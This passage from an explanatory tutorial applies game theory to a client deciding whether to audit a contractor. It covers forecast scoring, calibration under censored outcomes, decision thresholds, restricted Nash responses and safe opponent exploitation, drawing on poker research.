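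Ten jobs provide very little evidence for this ranking. The record is only 1.14 times as likely under the forecast of 0.54 as under a coin flip, and 4.1 times as likely as under equilibrium. A contractor that cut corners a third of the time would have a 21% chance of doing so on at least five of ten jobs, and the forecast of 0.54 would then score better than the equilibrium forecast despite being wrong. If 0.54 were exactly right, it would typically take about 26 jobs to reach ten-to-one odds against equilibrium, and about 720 to reach the same odds against a coin flip.

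Xie and colleagues follow two practices worth copying. In their main comparisons, they give a missing or invalid forecast a squared error of 1, so a method can't improve its average by skipping hard cases. They also estimate uncertainty by resampling whole matches, because rounds within a match are not independent.

### Calibration and missing outcomes

A forecaster is calibrated if its forecasts of 0.3 come true about 30% of the time, and likewise for other values. But some calibrated forecasts lead to better decisions than others. Suppose the contractor cuts corners on 10% of large jobs and 50% of small ones, and half of its jobs are large. A forecast of 0.3 for every job is calibrated, but a client who acts on it trusts the contractor on every job and earns 2.8 points per job. Separate forecasts of 0.1 for large jobs and 0.5 for small ones are also calibrated, and with them the client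 audits only the small jobs and earns 3.05. The separate forecasts also have a better Brier score, 0.17 against 0.21.

Checking calibration takes many jobs. If the client has 20 jobs with a forecast of 0.3, anything from 2 to 10 cases of corner-cutting would be unsurprising.

The client may also learn the quality of the work only on jobs it audits. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) analyses the same problem in poker, where a player who folds never shows their cards. Statistics from revealed hands are therefore a biased estimate of how the player acts across all hands, and collecting more of them makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias.

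Suppose the contractor cuts corners on 20% of jobs, and the client, acting on its suspicions, audits 60% of the bad jobs and 20% of the good ones. Then 43% of the audited jobs are bad. A forecast of 0.43 for every job would look accurate on the audited jobs, but it would wrongly lead the client to audit everything. The client should score its forecasts on jobs it picked for audit at random.

### When a better forecast earns less

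The client's threshold for auditing depends on how much it loses from each of two possible mistakes. It loses 1 point by auditing an honest job and 2 by trusting a bad one. In general, if taking a needless precaution loses A points and failing to take a needed one loses B, the precaution is worthwhile when the probability of trouble is above A/(A + B), which is 1/3 here. If auditing lowered the client's payoff by another half point, each mistake would lose 1.5 points and the threshold would be 1/2.

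A forecast error changes what the client does only if it puts the forecast on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose the true rate of corner-cutting is 0.4. A forecast of 0.30 has an expected Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the 0.40 for a forecast of 0.80. But a client who relies on the 0.30 forecast trusts the contractor and earns 2.4 points, while a client who relies on the 0.80 forecast audits and earns 2.6. A forecast on the wrong side of the threshold loses the client |3p − 1| points per job, where p is the true rate.

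On the ten jobs above, acting on the judgement forecast, the coin flip or the past frequency means auditing every time, which earns 2.4 points per job. Trusting every time would have earned 1.6. Under the equilibrium forecast, auditing and trusting still have the same expected payoff.

Language models show the same gap between accuracy and results. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to make good moves in hide-and-seek, where the threshold is 1/2, but did not train it to estimate probabilities. After training, it earned more in both roles against the opponent it had trained on. In a separate test, the mean squared error of its forecasts fell from 0.168 before training to 0.131 after, still far above the 0.052 of a constant forecast.

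The client should therefore record both each forecast's score and the points it would have earned. The score still matters because a change in payoffs moves the threshold. If the threshold moves from 1/3 to 1/2, a badly wrong forecast that was on the right side may now be on the wrong side.

### Two rival forecasts

The client's earlier calculations gave forecasts of 0.20 and 0.54, depending on what it assumed the contractor expected. If the client assigns probability s to the assumption behind the first forecast, its overall forecast is 0.20s + 0.54(1 − s). Trusting is better than auditing only if this is below 1/3, which requires s to be above about 0.61. The threshold for s is above one half because the client would lose about 0.6 points per job by wrongly trusting, but only about 0.4 by wrongly auditing.

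Here, ten jobs can be enough to decide whether to audit. If the agent cuts corners on six of them, that result is 42 times as likely under a corner-cutting rate of 0.54 as under a rate of 0.20. A client that initially gave the lower forecast a probability of 0.9 should now give it 0.18, and should audit.

But both forecasts could be wrong, so the client may care about the worst case. The maximin action has the best worst case. Always auditing guarantees the client at least 2 points per job, while always trusting guarantees only 0. Auditing each job with probability q guarantees an average of at least 2q points per job. The table compares four policies, and its third payoff column assumes that a contractor with g = 5 knows the audit rate and responds in its own interest.

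| Policy | Rate is 0.20 | Rate is 0.54 | Contractor best-responds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always trust | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Audit just over 60% | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.2 |
| Audit 80% | 2.9 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Always audit | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |

Auditing 80% of jobs raises the client's worst-case payoff by 1.6 points compared with always trusting. If the lower forecast is right, it lowers the client's payoff by only about 0.3 points. In a game where precautions lowered the payoff more, the client would have to give the forecast more weight.

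### Restricted Nash response

Poker researchers have studied such compromises for two decades. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) proposes the restricted Nash response for a player who has a model of the opponent but doubts that it is exact.

1. Choose a weight w between 0 and 1 for the model.
2. Modify the game so that a chance move, which only the opponent sees, forces the opponent to follow the model with probability w. Otherwise the opponent plays freely.
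3. Find a Nash equilibrium of the modified game and play your side of it.

A restricted Nash response is ordinary equilibrium play when w = 0 and a best response to the model when w = 1. In a two-player zero-sum game, a strategy's exploitability is how far its worst-case payoff falls below the value of the game, which is what the player earns in equilibrium. Johanson and colleagues prove that a restricted Nash response earns at least as much against the model as any strategy that is no more exploitable.

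The tests used poker programs of the time playing two-player limit Texas hold'em. For each of seven programs, the researchers computed a best response to a model of the program's play, typically built from five million hands, and a restricted response with an exploitability of about 100. The figures are in thousandths of a small bet won per hand, and a player who always folds loses 750. The averages cover eight opponents: the seven programs and a near-equilibrium one.

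| Target | Best response: target | Best response: average | Restricted: target | Restricted: average | Near-equilibrium: target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 | 36 |
| PsOpti6 | 330 | −14 | 234 | 57 | 123 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 | 93 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 | 41 |
| S1239 | 106 | 3 | 111 | 59 | 70 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 | 68 |
| S2298 | 33 | 2 | 31 | 54 | 17 |

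The near-equilibrium program averaged 56. The best responses beat their targets but lost to most other programs, including some very weak ones. The restricted responses kept much of the gain against most targets and avoided large losses against other opponents. Their averages are somewhat inflated because they include results against the target. Against the seven opponents other than A60, the restricted response to A60 won only 7 per hand, while the near-equilibrium program won 51.

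*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that the method needs many observations and can overfit the model. Johanson and Bowling's *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* presents a version that applies the weight separately at each decision, so a player can rely on the model most where it has the most data. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) extends the restricted response to games too large to solve in full.

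The audit game is not zero-sum, and its audit rate changes abruptly as the prediction is given more weight. If g = 5 and the model is the 0.20 forecast, the client audits 60% of jobs at every weight up to 5/6 and none at any higher weight. Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, found similar jumps in a five-move variant of rock-paper-scissors in which the players share some interests. In such games, giving the prediction more weight can even reduce what the player earns when the prediction is right.

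Their own method distinguishes a counterpart that pursues its own interests from one that does the forecaster as much harm as possible. In a zero-sum game, the two are the same. The method assumes that the counterpart follows the prediction with probability w and otherwise best-responds to the forecaster's policy. It then picks the policy with the highest expected payoff among those whose worst case is at most r below the maximin guarantee. With the 0.20 forecast and r = 0.4, the client audits 80% of jobs for any value of w.

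### Safe exploitation

*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) lets a player risk only what it has already gained from the opponent's mistakes. According to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023), the 2015 paper disproved Ganzfried and Sandholm's earlier conjecture that no player could exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game.

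The player keeps an allowance k, which starts at zero. After each round,

k ← k + (expected payoff of the player's strategy against what the opponent did) − (value of the game)

If the player can't see everything the opponent did, it assumes the most damaging possibility that fits what it saw. One version of the algorithm plays an equilibrium strategy until a best response to its model of the opponent would lose at most k in the worst case, and then plays that best response. Another adjusts its strategy gradually, never risking more than it has gained so far in expectation.

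Some games never produce an allowance. In matching pennies, an equilibrium player tosses a fair coin and earns the same on average whatever the opponent does, so k stays at zero and the player can't safely exploit even an opponent that always plays heads. Poker can produce one, and researchers have applied the algorithms successfully to small versions of it.

Jeary and Turrini extend the method to players who have only an approximate equilibrium by replacing the value of the game with the worst-case payoff of the strategy the player would otherwise use. The client can likewise use the payoff of 2 that always auditing guarantees. An audited honest job gives the client 3, which adds 1 to the allowance. Trusting a job risks 2, and if the client can't check unaudited jobs, it has to treat each one as bad and deduct the full 2. It can therefore trust one job for every two honest jobs it has audited.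 An honest contractor then earns the client an average of 3.33 per job instead of 3, and no contractor can push the average below 2. The client should use the allowance at irregular times, because a contractor that learned the schedule could hold the average to exactly 2.

### Certifying the response

The agent in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) checks each response directly instead of relying on the method that produced it. It looks for actions that the opponent takes clearly more or less often than in equilibrium, builds a cautious model from the confirmed differences, and computes restricted responses with several weights. Before using a response, it calculates the most that any opponent could win against it and discards the response if that amount exceeds a fixed limit. An error in the model can reduce the agent's gains but can't raise its expected loss above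 the limit.

Li and Huang tested their method in Leduc hold'em, a toy poker game with a six-card deck, against 24 scripted opponents. With a budget of 0.15 chips per hand, the agent gained 0.209 chips over equilibrium play, while a perfectly informed best response would have gained 1.169. Li and Huang stress that the agent gained 6.2 times as much as a rule that waits for proof of profit before exploiting an opponent. The comparison with a simpler method, a restricted response with a constant weight of 0.5, is more informative. That method gained 0.193 and also stayed within the budget, though nothing in its design guaranteed this. Playing a full best response half of the time and equilibrium otherwise gained 0.227, but a well-informed opponent could have won 2.04 per hand against that strategy.

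This caution delays exploitation and can prevent it. Against 12 opponents with small deviations spread over many decisions, the agent began exploiting only one within 800 hands, five within 2,400 and seven within 5,000. In a slightly larger game, it gained nothing from three opponents that a best response would have beaten by at least 1.3 chips per hand, because they blundered in situations that came up too rarely.

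Guo considers how fast a player can gather such evidence without breaking its worst-case guarantee. The number of hands required is inversely proportional to how often a safe strategy can bring about the decision the player wants to observe. Accepting a larger worst-case loss lets the player bring about that decision more often, with diminishing returns. In the audit game, auditing is both the safest action and the most informative.

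### Feigned patterns

The main objection to acting on forecasts is that it makes the forecaster exploitable. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) describes an opponent that plays one way at first and then exploits the response this provokes. An opponent gains nothing by misleading an equilibrium player this way, because an equilibrium player ignores past play.

Suppose the client uses the past frequency of corner-cutting as its forecast. After 20 honest jobs the forecast is 0.05, and the contractor can cut corners on the next ten before the forecast rises above 1/3. With g = 5, the contractor gains 30 points on those ten jobs compared with working honestly, and the client loses 20 compared with auditing them. The contractor gives up little to set up this deception, because honest work is its better choice on any job the client audits.

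A loss budget answers this objection well in zero-sum games. Li and Huang tested their agent against an opponent that showed a strong pattern until the agent began to exploit it, then switched to a best response. The agent lost an average of 0.009 chips per hand with the budget, compared with 1.25 without it.

Equilibrium play isn't safe in the audit game. *StratFormer* (2026) notes that an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player's worst-case performance in two-player zero-sum games. The guarantee doesn't extend to games in which the players' interests partly coincide. A client that plays its equilibrium strategy for g = 5 audits 60% of jobs and earns only 1.2 points per job if the contractor always cuts corners. It would be safer always auditing. The contractor needn't be malicious to cut corners every time, because if g is really 8, doing so at that audit rate earns it 3.2 points per job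 instead of 2.

Maximin play has its own weakness outside zero-sum games, where, as Damer and Gini point out, the counterpart may have a move that hurts the forecaster whatever she does. If the contractor could ruin the client's project at will, every policy would have the same worst case, so a limit on worst-case losses would not rule any out. The client then has to judge whether the contractor would want to ruin the project. Damer and Gini expect deception to be less of a problem the more the players' interests coincide.

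The guarantee doesn't hold with three or more players, even in zero-sum games. Jeary and Turrini call the optimal strategy in such games an open question, though a player can still measure its risks against the worst case of its usual strategy.

### A checklist for the whole task

1. List both sides' actions and payoffs, and calculate the probability at which your decision changes.
2. Find out what the counterpart can see and remember, including your past choices, your policy and whether it is in a trial.
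3. Rule out actions that are worse for the counterpart whatever you do. If only one is left, forecast it.
4. Put ranges on the counterpart's aims and beliefs, calculate a forecast, and see which range affects your decision most.
5. Calculate the equilibrium and logit-response forecasts. If every plausible forecast is on the same side of your threshold, act.
6. Otherwise, collect evidence on the inputs that matter, from past choices, similar agents or trials, and discount whatever comes from different conditions.
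7. If the counterpart learns, compare whole policies over the jobs that remain instead of deciding one job at a time.
8. Write down each forecast before the outcome, and score it against uniform chance, past frequencies and equilibrium on randomly chosen cases.
9. Weight the surviving forecasts, and compare the best response with the maximin action. Decide how much you can afford to lose if every forecast is wrong.
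10. Keep making some random checks, and reconsider the forecast whenever the counterpart's model, prompt or incentives change.
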